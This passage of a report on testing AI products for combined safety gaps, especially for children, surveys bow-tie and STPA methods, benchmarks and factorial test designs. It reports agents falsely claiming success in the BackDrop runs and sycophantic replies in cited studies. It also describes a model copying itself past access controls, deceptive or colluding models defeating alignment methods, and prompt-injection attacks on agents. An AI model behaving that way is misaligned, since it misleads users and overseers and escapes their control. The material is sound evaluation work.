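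There is less direct evidence on content filters. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three and found that two agreed substantially about what to flag, while Llama Guard agreed less with the others. The audit did not measure whether the filters make the same mistakes, but its results suggest which pairs a company might test first.

### Shared weaknesses in training methods

The question also arises for the methods that make models behave well in the first place. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, compares seven such methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. These include a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour, several AI systems colluding, and tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing it.

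The three methods that take the fewest resources to use are learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. They consider representation engineering, which reads and changes a model's internal states, a promising addition because it has a different set of weaknesses. They also argue that researchers should often favour a method with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. Yang's crude list of 50 patterns is a small example of a method that is useful because its weaknesses are different.

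Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than measurement, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. They are also inconsistent about one method, iterated amplification, which they describe in the text as possibly prone to deception and collusion but mark in the summary table as safe from both. Knowing that two methods share a weakness is also not enough to estimate how often they would fail together. The modest lesson for a bow-tie is that training a model with three similar methods still produces one barrier, "model refuses", rather than three.

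### How people have used bow-ties for AI

Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk-assessment techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recommended bow-ties to AI companies as a simple way to examine their controls. One of their examples is a model that copies itself during training. The preventive controls include barriers that restrict access by the model and by staff, and the reactive controls again include physical access controls for both. If a model has copied itself by getting past the access controls, the same controls may not contain the copies.

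They acknowledge that a bow-tie assumes causes lead to consequences in a straight line and leaves out interactions between causes, consequences and controls. They also note that it often records what people already know instead of producing new knowledge, and that a detailed bow-tie could help an attacker.

Later work has put bow-ties inside larger risk models. Touzet and colleagues sketch one around the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent, with tests and limits on computing power on the left and plans for an internationally coordinated shutdown on the right. Such a diagram is hard to quantify. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, people disagree about the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as their probabilities. A bow-tie for an ordinary chatbot is easier to quantify, since the company can test most of the barriers.

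For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. The developers worked on AI agents for tasks such as customer support. Each developer filled in a bow-tie on an online whiteboard, putting one risk that their team had tried to reduce in the centre and adding its causes, preventive controls, consequences and protective controls.

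The most common controls were narrowing what the agent could do (15 of 35 developers), checking its actions before or after they took effect (14), and ordinary software practices such as testing and backups (14). Many of these checks were language models, and 17 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent. One described adding such a check as "introducing another point of failure". Another had put up a disclaimer about possible errors and called it "a crappy solution", and a disclaimer doesn't count as a barrier under LOPA's tests.

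In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Using a second language model as a judge would technically follow this advice, but on Yang's figures it would add less than half as much as an independent layer would.

The IBM study included only developers from one company who already had experience of reducing risks. It used the bow-ties to prompt discussion, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether the controls worked or whether drawing the diagram revealed anything new. Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job. This matters for combined gaps because a developer in that position can add another team's filter to the diagram without knowing what it depends on.

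### The same combination in a bow-tie and in STPA

In the STPA loss scenario, a thirteen-year-old in adult mode answered late notifications, and her late-night use led the age predictor to estimate a higher age. A bow-tie diagram of the same product shows how much depends on that predictor, which STPA's long list of scenarios would not make obvious. Nine boxes in the diagram weaken when the predictor gets her age wrong, which is a strong reason to make fewer protections depend on it.

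The bow-tie can't show why the age predictor goes wrong. The user's nightly visits are a consequence on the right side, and the predictor is a barrier on the left. The arrows run only from left to right, so the diagram can't include the effect of the visits on the predictor. Analysts using STPA find this effect when they list each controller's inputs. They can then add "late-night use after a notification" to the bow-tie as something that weakens the age predictor.

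Koessler and Schuett advise starting with a bow-tie and using STPA for complex issues, since STPA takes much longer to learn and apply. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) found that STPA took inexperienced analysts longer than fault trees or failure mode and effects analysis, but covered more software safety requirements. The experiment did not test bow-ties, which include a fault tree as one half.

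The bow-tie is enough when it already shows a path with no working barrier. For example, Grok's image editor undressed people in photographs on a plain request, and the gap was clear without STPA. Using both methods is worth the effort when a serious harm is possible and the bow-tie shows several barriers relying on the same signal, or when a consequence might feed back into a cause. The example product meets both conditions. A homework helper with the same rules for everyone, no companions and no public feed has far fewer connections to analyze with STPA, so its team could reasonably stop at the bow-tie.

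## Why tests of separate components miss combined failures

Most AI tests start from one part of the product, usually the model, whereas STPA and bow-tie analysis start from a drawing of the whole product. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the safety evaluations that existed in October 2023 and found that most examined a system's outputs, while few examined people using it or its effects on society. They compare this approach with the older engineering practice of assessing each part and adding up the results. Like Leveson and Thomas, they consider that practice unsuitable where people and software interact freely.

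Kasneci and Kasneci call safety an emergent property of everything a company deploys, because a change that helps in one place can do damage in another. For example, letting a chatbot search documents may make its answers more accurate, but the chatbot may also follow hostile instructions in a document. A test of accuracy would measure the improvement and miss the new risk.

### The cascade argument

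Neumann and Singh (2026) develop this argument in the most detail in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They use the term "cascade" for a process in which each component's output changes what the next one does, and the effects build up along the chain. A component can be anything that shapes how a model handles information, such as a filter, a document search or a stored user preference. Components can amplify, weaken or cancel one another's effects, so a test of one component may miss a danger or overstate one.

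In one imagined example, a company offers its staff a chatbot for mental-health support. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The product looks up her recent messages, which mention deadlines and late-night work. An outside service classifies the case as a mental-health crisis, the company's server receives a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply based on that plan. The company now has a formal report on the employee, although she may only have had a bad afternoon.

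The database found the right messages, and the model wrote a suitable reply to the crisis it was told about. A better component test might have caught the classifier's mistake, but a test that used single sentences would have left out the old messages. It also would not have shown that a wrong answer leads straight to a formal report.

Neumann and Singh call this chain of effects a component cascade. They call the division of control over it among people and companies a "stakeholder cascade". One company may run the classifier, another may publish the model, and the employer may configure the server. Each can usually see and change only its own part. Publishing the model's weights would not solve this, because the software around the model would stay hidden. The chain also varies from message to message, since a different classifier result would have sent the employee's message down another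 path. Some components influence one another through loops, which may make it impossible to say how much each contributed. Neumann and Singh compare this to a blended soup, from which nobody can remove a bad ingredient.

Suppose the company behind the example chatbot rents both its model and its content classifier. The model's maker knows how often the model refuses, the classifier's maker knows how often the classifier misses something, and the chatbot company knows which accounts are in teen mode. No one knows how often all three protections fail for the same child. This is the same as the four-team problem, except that contracts and trade secrets now separate the teams.

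Existing audits mostly test a model's abilities, vary one component while holding the others fixed, or examine a finished application from outside. An application audit can catch a combined failure but often can't identify its cause. Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace data through the chain and compare different configurations.

Their paper does not measure any cascades, audit a real product, compare a chain's failure rate with those of its parts, or estimate how often cascades cause harm. They write that unintended failures become "inevitable" when components interact in ways that no single party can observe. Perrow was equally pessimistic, but he added that system accidents are rare.

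### How a product's behaviour differs from its model's

Researchers have tested the simpler question of whether a product behaves like the model inside it. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the ordinary chat website and the API, which lets software query a model directly. Across nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

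Some differences were much larger. In a test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the writer's side in both versions of a dispute 28 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. Some rankings also changed. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). Adding publicly circulated versions of the websites' hidden instructions to the API prompts barely reduced the gap in accuracy. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the website and the API used the same model, so part of the gap may come from differences between models.

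Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudo-scientific ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat interface. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and ran the other way. An assessor therefore can't work out a product's score by adding a fixed amount to the API score. The sizes of these differences are rough, because each condition had only 14 conversations and the human graders agreed only moderately.

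The result for ChatGPT-4o suggests that a product can be safer than its model. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that a product may inherit a model's tendency to behave badly without inheriting the rate that testers measured, because other controls can stop that behaviour from doing harm. But neither experiment shows which layers made the difference. Both also avoided carrying memory between conversations, one of the features that most distinguish a product from a bare model.

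### What 1,331 incidents can and can't show

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 public reports of incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. The OECD's incident monitor supplied 1,143 of the reports, the AIAAIC repository 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. The incidents involve chatbots, image generators, recommendation feeds, toys and a driverless taxi.

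Researchers coded the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and one primary failure mode, meaning the failure most directly linked to the harm. After a pilot, two people coded each remaining incident independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Family of failures | Incidents | Share | Main types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and governance | 779 | 59% | Use that violates the norms of its setting (398), breaches of rules (227), over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design (146) |
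| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour and technical faults | 196 | 15% | Unreliability (128), fabrication (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Harm therefore appeared alongside deployment failures, governance failures or misuse about five times as often as alongside model defects. The most common harms to children concerned dignity and identity (475 incidents), mostly through sexualised depictions, followed by psychological harm (409). Jiao and colleagues conclude that model-level evaluations are necessary but not enough to anticipate the routes to harm that appear most often in the reports.

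This depends on how people classify failures. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement was 0.67 for failure modes and 0.73 for harm categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By convention, firm conclusions need agreement above 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failure modes provisional.

The coders had most trouble telling violations of norms from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Those disagreements don't affect the totals in the table, because both categories in each pair belong to the same family. Disagreements about whether the model or its setting failed could change the totals. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this as primarily a violation of norms, but another coder might classify it as a model failure. If half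 of the 398 violations of norms were really model failures, deployment would still account for more incidents than the model, 580 to 395. If all of them were, the model would account for more, 594 to 381.

The study can't measure how often gaps combine, because its dataset records only one primary failure mode for each incident. In 2025, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, but the dataset counts only the detector's error.

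Jiao and colleagues nevertheless write that severe harms to children usually have several causes. They point out that each major type of harm appears with several failure modes. For example, among the 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, the primary failure was a violation of norms in 138, malicious use in 100 and a breach of rules in 78. But these are different incidents, so the same counts could arise even if every incident had exactly one cause.

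They also describe a companion app whose protections "fail predictably in combination". Children can lie about their age, app-store ratings don't control what happens inside the app, and safety tests judge one reply at a time. The example product has similar weaknesses, so the argument is relevant here, but the companion app only illustrates the problem and doesn't show how often such failures occur.

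Recording every failure that contributed to an incident would be a big improvement, but it still wouldn't show how much more dangerous gaps are in combination than separately. The reports come mainly from English-language news, lawsuits and regulators, which cover sudden, shocking events more readily than slow ones such as growing dependence on an AI companion. One product can also account for many incidents. A product with the same gaps but no reported harm never enters the dataset, so there is nothing to compare the harmful cases with.

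### What child-safety benchmarks leave out

Most child-safety benchmarks test models rather than whole products. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), for example, consists of 200 adversarial prompts. Newer benchmarks cover subtler risks but still omit much of the product.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice danger before it becomes explicit. Some of its 500 prompts are written as if from a child, who may be in crisis or attached to a chatbot, and others as if from someone who wants to manipulate or track a child. Three language models judge the replies, using a procedure calibrated against ratings by parents and a clinician. Seven leading models gave unacceptable replies to between 2% and 58% of prompts. Each prompt gets a single reply, so the benchmark can test how a model answers a child who already depends on it, but not whether two months of daily-use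 streaks would make her dependent.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces KIDBench, which covers ages 7 to 11. Thirteen models answered the same 500 questions under three conditions: with no sign that the user was a child, with hints that the user was a child, and with an instruction stating the child's age. Compared with no sign, hints raised the average score by 0.89 points on a five-point scale, and the instruction raised it by 1.67. In separate five-turn conversations, answers often got worse as the conversation went on. Stating the age improved answers overall but did not significantly slow the decline.

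In a real product, the age check determines whether the model gets that instruction. KIDBench measures how a model behaves with and without it, but an assessor also needs to know how often the product supplies it. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports a similar effect on another benchmark, KORA, where stating the child's age raised scores by 26 points on average. Suppose the example product's model handles 50% of risky conversations well without knowing the user's age and 76% when it knows. If the age check recognises 90% of children, the product handles 73% of their conversations well. If it recognises only 40%, the figure is 60%, even though the model's benchmark scores are the same.

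KORA has since built a test of finished products, KORA Apps. A language model playing a child used 11 apps through their normal interfaces, with 104 conversations in each. KORA separately made 22 checks of features such as sign-up and account settings, comparing a minor's account with an adult's. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of the conversations failed. Ten apps accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without any warning. The apps' settings generally looked safer than their conversations, a difference that a review of the settings alone would have missed.

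| | CAREBench | KIDBench | KORA Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Model | Model | Finished app |
| Length | One reply | One reply or five turns | Short conversations |
| User's age | At most implied by the prompt | Absent, hinted at or stated | Given at sign-up if the app requires it |
| Account settings | Not tested | Not tested | Checked separately from conversations |
| Effect of notifications and sharing | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
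| Effect of weeks of use | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

KORA Apps comes closest to a product-level evaluation, but it scores conversations and settings separately before merging them into one grade. The grade therefore can't show whether weak settings made bad conversations more likely. With only 104 conversations, an app's failure rate is also uncertain by up to about ten percentage points either way, and four conversations per risk are too few to tell much about any single risk. The account-based tests of Grok and ChatGPT examined more features together, but they too lasted weeks at most for any one account.

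### The case for component tests

Component tests are easy to run on a large scale. Arif and colleagues analysed 6,500 answers to just one version of their questions, while Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste messages into ChatGPT by hand. Torney says in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that a full assessment with test accounts can take weeks, by which time the product may have changed. Component tests also give somewhat more consistent results. When Wang and colleagues asked the same question twice, the two results agreed 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% on the websites.

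Tests of separate components also help developers find faults. Herlin, in *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer*, describes how one company, MyDD.ai, scored 88.3% overall on KORA's conversation test but only 61.9% on risks to a child's development, such as answering for the child instead of guiding her. Another company, Pebble, changed its instructions to the model and ran the test again to see whether the change had worked. A single grade for the whole product would have given either company much less information about what to fix.

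Even a good product-level result is hard to interpret without component tests. Suppose 1% of harmful requests get past all three of a product's barriers. Each barrier might miss about 22% and fail independently of the others, or one barrier might miss 1% while the other two do nothing. If an update disabled the best barrier, about 5% of harmful requests would get through in the first case and all of them in the second. Measuring how two gaps interact also requires knowing the harm from each one alone, but a test of the finished product measures only their combined harm.

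Some faults are serious enough to fix without studying how they combine with others. For example, a model that fails more than half of CAREBench's prompts needs work before anyone tests whether a share button adds to the risk.

### What outside testers can reach

Anyone can pay to query many models through an API, or open accounts and use a product as a customer would. With accounts, testers can vary the stated age, the visible settings and the length of a conversation. But automating these tests is difficult. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries in three hours to stay within the providers' limits, and they warn that terms of service may restrict automated browsing even for research.

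Outsiders also can't see the layers between the model and the reply, such as routing, personalisation and output filtering, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. The product may also change during a study without their knowing. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed.

Outside testers also lack usage data. They can see what happens to test accounts they create, but not how many real children share a story or answer a notification at eleven at night. Herlin asks AI companies to release anonymised data of this kind, because only the companies can see how children's use changes over time.

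The company selling a product may lack some of this access too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that many applications rely on another company's model, which may change outside the application owner's control. A chatbot company could test its age check, filter and model together and then find that the model had changed. But unlike outsiders, it can usually switch off its own protections one at a time in a test copy and count what gets through.

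## Experiments that measure gaps together

Switching off one protection at a time shows what each contributes while the others still work. To learn what two gaps do together, a tester also has to run the product with both and compare the result with each gap alone and with neither. Few AI experiments do this, but a large one appeared in September 2026.

### Four hazards, alone and together

Misleading messages and technical faults can interfere with AI agents that do tasks for people in other apps. Lia and Dipta (2026) measured the effect of such problems in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. Their benchmark, BackDrop, gives an agent a task in a simulated world of nine apps. One such task is to change a payment account's password to one the user has chosen. BackDrop then repeats the task with each of four hazards separately, and again with all four together. "Hazard"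 here means a disturbance in the agent's surroundings, a looser meaning than in STPA.

| Version | What happens in the password task | Tasks completed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing gets in the way | 69.5% | |
| Authority | A contact emails to suggest a different password | 37.7% | 31.8 |
| Injection | A fake email from the payment company asks for the new password | 62.8% | 6.7 |
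| Boundary | A friend's email asks for the new password by text message, which means using an app the task doesn't need | 53.6% | 15.9 |
| Fault | The change returns an error that doesn't show whether it worked | 56.6% | 12.9 |
| All four | All of these | 31.3% | 38.2 |

These are averages over 16 models. The study used 618 tasks in 3,678 variants, with more than 200,000 runs in total. All variants of a task have the same instruction and correct result, so the hazards explain nearly all of the difference in success.

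Tested separately, the four hazards reduced task completion by a total of 67.3 percentage points. If these losses added up, agents facing all four hazards would complete only 2.2% of tasks. The losses can't add up this way for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol's separate losses total 125.5 points, which is more than the 92.5% of clean tasks it completed.

Multiplying gives the prediction for hazards that act independently. Authority left the agents with 54% of their clean successes, injection with 90%, boundary with 77% and fault with 81%:

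expected success = 69.5% × 0.54 × 0.90 × 0.77 × 0.81 = about 21%

The agents completed 31.3% of the tasks, and each of the 16 models did better than predicted. The hazards' effects therefore overlapped, probably because they often caused the same tasks to fail.

Some hazards may also have weakened each other's effects. Four models did better with all four hazards than with authority alone. Claude Opus 5, for example, completed 45.8% of tasks with all four and 35.4% with authority alone. On average, agents obeyed the contact's instruction in 43.1% of runs when it was the only hazard, and in 36.5% when the other three were also present. Several odd requests at once may have made agents more cautious, but success rates can't confirm that.

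The study also found some evidence of interaction. Of the failures that the grader flagged in the combined runs, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. Lia and Dipta call this an upper bound because they paired runs by attempt number, and agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. Suppose a hazard makes an agent fail in half of all runs, whatever else is present. Half of the failures in the combined runs would then be paired with a single-hazard run in which the agent succeeded, and would be wrongly counted as interactions. The figure covers only 13 models, since the budget allowed a single attempt for the other three.

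Some effects that seem to come from combining hazards come from just one of them. Agents falsely claimed a success or an action in 27.4% of clean runs, 59.3% of runs with only the authority hazard, and 61.4% of combined runs.

### What the overlap means for safety gaps

On average, the four hazards together did more damage than the worst one alone, but far less than the sum of their separate losses.

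Overlap also makes separate tests overstate the benefit of repairs. Injection, boundary and fault lowered success by a total of 35.5 points when tested separately, but removing all three from the combined version, and leaving authority, would raise success by only 6.4 points.

Separate tests also ranked the models inaccurately. Multiplying each model's own retention rates puts Claude Opus 5 thirteenth of 16 when all four hazards are present, but it actually came third.

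This is real evidence against a general rule that gaps multiply one another's effects, but it has little bearing on barriers in a row. Any one of BackDrop's hazards can spoil a task by itself, and a spoiled task can't fail a second time, so some overlap is almost inevitable. With barriers in a row, by contrast, losing one matters most when the others are already gone. The example product has both arrangements. A teenager can reach restricted content by asking for it, through a companion's drift, or from the feed, and these three routes may well overlap as BackDrop's hazards did. On the first route, the age check and the filter stand in a row, and BackDrop has no equivalent arrangement.

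There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to consumer products. The people in BackDrop's world are simulated, each run lasts at most 70 steps, and the outcome measured is whether the agent finished the errand, not whether the user was unharmed. The instructions told agents never to ask anyone to confirm, which ruled out the most sensible response to an odd request. The size of the loss also depends on where the researchers planted each hazard. Injected text reduced agents' clean successes by 3.6% when it arrived by email and by 24.3% when it arrived as a text message.

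### Pairs that did worse than expected

Overlap is not universal, even among hazards that can each do damage alone. Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, had five language models play doctor to simulated patients in 85 cases. The patients cooperated, or showed one difficult behaviour, or showed two at once, for a total of 7,225 consultations. Doctors facing cooperative patients reached the right diagnosis 79% of the time on average. Multiplying the effects of the separate behaviours gives the expected accuracy for each pair:

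| Patient's two behaviours | Expected accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Invents symptoms, speaks incoherently | 58% | 41% |
| Invents symptoms, withholds facts | 49% | 40% |
| Invents symptoms, denies findings | 49% | 37% |
| Withholds facts, dominates the conversation | 62% | 67% |
| Withholds facts, speaks incoherently | 71% | 69% |
| Withholds facts, denies findings | 60% | 60% |

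The first row is the closest these experiments come to showing a gap that is harmless alone but harmful when combined with another. With incoherent speech alone, accuracy rose slightly, to 81%. It fell to 56% with invented symptoms alone and to 41% with both. A tester who tried incoherent speech only by itself would have dismissed it as harmless.

All three pairs that did worse than expected involve invented symptoms. The three pairs without them did about as well as they would if the behaviours had independent effects. The interactions therefore came from this one behaviour, rather than from a general tendency for difficult behaviours to compound.

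Luo and colleagues also looked at cases that a doctor got right with a cooperative patient and with each behaviour alone. With both behaviours together, the doctor failed in 35% to 44% of these cases when the patient invented symptoms, and in 11% to 16% for the three pairs of behaviours that showed no interaction on average. Each consultation ran only once, so chance probably explains some of these failures, and some of BackDrop's 18.9%.

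*ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports that agents that use software tools generally did worse under two disturbances together than under either alone, and describes this as negative interaction. That result isn't enough to show an interaction, because two independent disturbances would also lower performance more together than either would alone. The study also left out pairs that brought success close to zero and pairs without an interpretable mechanism, so its five pairs can't show how common interactions are.

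### Experiments on AI safeguards

A few recent studies vary the protections rather than the problems they guard against. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026) tested two safeguards for agents that look up documents, in all four combinations. Keeping track of earlier behaviour lowered the success rate of attacks by 26.4 percentage points, and checking at several stages instead of one lowered it by 13.6. The study describes the gain from using both as more than additive. A company with both safeguards therefore benefits from the combination, but losing either one would weaken its protection more than that safeguard's separate score suggests.

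Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, varied three things at once for a team of language models running a simulated control room. They switched a set of ten guardrails on or off, included or left out an advisor (another copy of the same model), and started from either normal conditions or an accident. Attackers succeeded in these shares of sessions when the simulation started normally:

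| Safeguards | GPT-5.4 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Advisor only | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Guardrails only | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |

Each safeguard alone helped a little with both models. Together, they stopped nearly every attack with GPT-5.4 Mini but seemed to do harm with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the Claude advisor approved many requests that the GPT advisor had vetoed, which may be one reason. Even with GPT-5.4 Mini, combining the safeguards didn't help when the simulation started with an accident. Attackers then succeeded in 29.2% of sessions with both safeguards, compared with 23.6% with neither.

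These results are uncertain because each figure comes from about 72 sessions. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the combined safeguards did 11 points better than the sum of their separate effects, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they did 15 points worse than the sum, with a margin of about 22. Chance alone could explain either difference from the sum, although a fall from 26.4% to 1.4% is too large to be chance. Lee, Choi and colleagues want repeated runs before anyone relies on the most extreme figures. The safer conclusion is that a company can't assume safeguards tested around one model will combine in the same way around another.

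### Sixteen versions of the example product

A full factorial design tests every combination of a set of features. Suppose the example product's designers want to study four gaps: an adult label on a teenager's account, notifications with streaks, a companion that remembers, and the share button. Each is either present or absent, which gives 16 configurations. The designers can use the results to calculate the effect of each gap, the interactions of all six pairs, and the interactions among three or four gaps.

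The design uses runs efficiently because every run helps to measure every gap. With 100 runs in each configuration, the designers can measure the effect of the share button by comparing the 800 runs that have it with the 800 that don't, then reuse the same 1,600 runs for the other three gaps. But each further feature doubles the number of configurations, so ten features would need 1,024. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) studied two families of defences without a full factorial, in order to get a cleaner account of what each family does. It acknowledges that only a full factorial would have measured how its defences interact.

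A half-fraction runs half of the configurations. For the example product, the designers could run the eight with an even number of gaps. They could still separate each gap's own effect from the effect of any pair, but they could not separate a pair's effect from that of the other two gaps. In these eight configurations, memory and sharing match (both present or both absent) whenever the adult label and notifications do. If harm is unusually high in those runs, the designers can't tell which pair is responsible. JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs* describes the same confounding in a manufacturing experiment with four factors. Running the other eight configurations later completes the set of 16 and removes the problem, as NIST's statistics handbook explains.

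Five configurations are enough if the aim is only to try every pair of settings at least once. One such set has each gap alone, plus all four together. For example, the adult label and the share button are both present in the combined version, each appears without the other once, and both are absent in the remaining two. Engineers call such a set a covering array, and for large products it requires far fewer tests than trying every combination. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of 20 settings with ten values each. Testing every possible combination would take 10^20 tests, but one tool covers every pair of values with 180.

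A covering array can reveal that something breaks, but it can't measure interactions. Five results can't separate four individual effects from six pairwise ones. BackDrop has the same limitation because its versions are these five plus a clean one. It shows that four hazards overlap, but not which pairs do.

### Why interactions take more data

The effect of one gap is a difference between two averages. An interaction is a difference between two such differences, and each of those uses only half of the data. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works through the consequences. If N runs split evenly and results vary with standard deviation σ, the uncertainty (standard error) is:

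for one gap's average effect: 2σ ÷ √N

for the interaction of two gaps: 4σ ÷ √N

Halving an uncertainty takes four times the data, so detecting an interaction as large as the gap's own effect takes four times as many runs as detecting that effect. An interaction half as large takes 16 times as many, and one twice as large takes no more. The sample sizes in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* follow the same rule, rising from 664 people to 2,656 and then 10,624 as the interaction halves twice.

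An experiment that is too small can miss an interaction or exaggerate it. Gelman considers a study that has an 80% chance of detecting a main effect, where the interaction is half the size of that effect. The study has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and when it does, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. A team that tests many pairs of features on little data and reports the few that stand out will therefore mostly report exaggerated effects.

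Suppose 2% of the example product's month-long test runs end in harm with neither gap, 6% with only the adult label, 4% with only notifications, and 16% with both. The adult label then raises the harm rate by 8 points on average, and the additive interaction is also 8 points. Having an 80% chance of detecting the label's effect takes about 300 runs in total, and having the same chance of detecting the interaction takes about 1,200. If only 12% of runs with both gaps end in harm, the interaction is 4 points, and the same chance of detecting it takes about 4,300 runs.

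### How many conditions a failure needs

Whether interactions are worth searching for depends partly on how common they are. The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have counted how many conditions must coincide to cause a fault. Kuhn and colleagues reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls and found that testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of the faults. The most complicated fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six.

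NIST's *Our Research Program* describes the same pattern in thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls it the interaction rule and reports that in several studies, testing every combination of four to six factors found all the faults that exhaustive testing found. If chatbots followed the rule, testers could skip combinations of seven or more features.

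This evidence is incomplete. Only 109 of the 342 device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. Failure reports also cover only faults that someone noticed and could reproduce, so they probably over-represent simple ones. Testing pairs was not always enough. In the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, pairwise tests caught over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in the engine and interfaces.

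The rule may also suit chatbots badly. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. The loss scenario of the thirteen-year-old needs an adult label, late notifications, a companion with memory and a share button, and it unfolds in a particular order over five weeks. Afternoon-long tests of pairs would miss it because they would combine too few of these features and end too soon.

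Failure reports also count conditions without measuring how much worse a combination makes things. Factorial experiments do measure that, and planners commonly expect single factors to matter most, pairs less, and larger groups least. Li examined regularities among single effects and interactions in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments in *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*. The results of a half-fraction are easy to read only if most interactions are small, and nobody has yet collected enough factorial experiments on chatbots to know whether most interactions are small there.

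### A test plan for the example product

The company behind the example product could measure its own interactions with a full factorial on a sealed test copy. The conditions should come from loss scenarios, because a random choice of features would mostly test combinations that nobody has a reason to fear. For the thirteen-year-old's scenario, they would be:

| Gap | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
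| Wrong age | Product holds the account in teen mode | Product holds the account in adult mode |
| Pull to return | No streaks or notifications | Streaks, and notifications until midnight |
| Memory | Companion forgets the story every night | Companion remembers everything |
| Sharing | No share button | Share button under every reply |

In each run, a language model plays a thirteen-year-old for 30 simulated days at about 35 turns a day. The company can move the test copy's clock forward, so a simulated month takes hours. A test must never generate sexual content with a child's persona, which could be illegal even in a sealed copy. Testers can instead use a stand-in such as gambling advice, which can pass through the same teen mode, filter and feed, although the filter may be better or worse at catching it than sexual content.

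The feed needs its own sealed copy, which runs the real recommender with simulated viewers, including classmates. No post can leave this copy, because a successful test would otherwise show restricted content to real children.

Testers should count completed harmful sequences, because a single bad reply shows little about how the gaps act together. The public sequence is complete when the simulated girl has received restricted content, she has posted it with the name of her school, and a classmate's account has seen it. This sequence requires a share button, so every other gap will appear to interact with sharing, which is true but uninformative. Testers should therefore also count a private sequence, which is complete when she has received restricted content on five different days.

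Logs should record every step the girl reaches and whether she encountered each condition. In BackDrop, the contact's instruction reached the agents in only 77% of the combined runs, and an agent that never opened the message can't be counted as having resisted it. Similarly, a run in which the girl never sees a notification can't show that notifications are harmless.

The weakest point of the plan is how often the simulated teenager answers a notification. The language model playing her doesn't get lonely or proud of a story, so the measured effect of notifications could simply reflect its script. The company can set the response rate from its records of real teenagers, then repeat some runs with a higher and a lower rate to see whether the conclusions change.

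Holding accounts in one mode measures how much an age error matters but not how often it happens. To measure how often, the company needs a second group of accounts with the age predictor running. This group should include teenagers with false birth dates, some with late notifications and some without. It should also include ordinary adults, so that the company learns how many adults it restricts by mistake.

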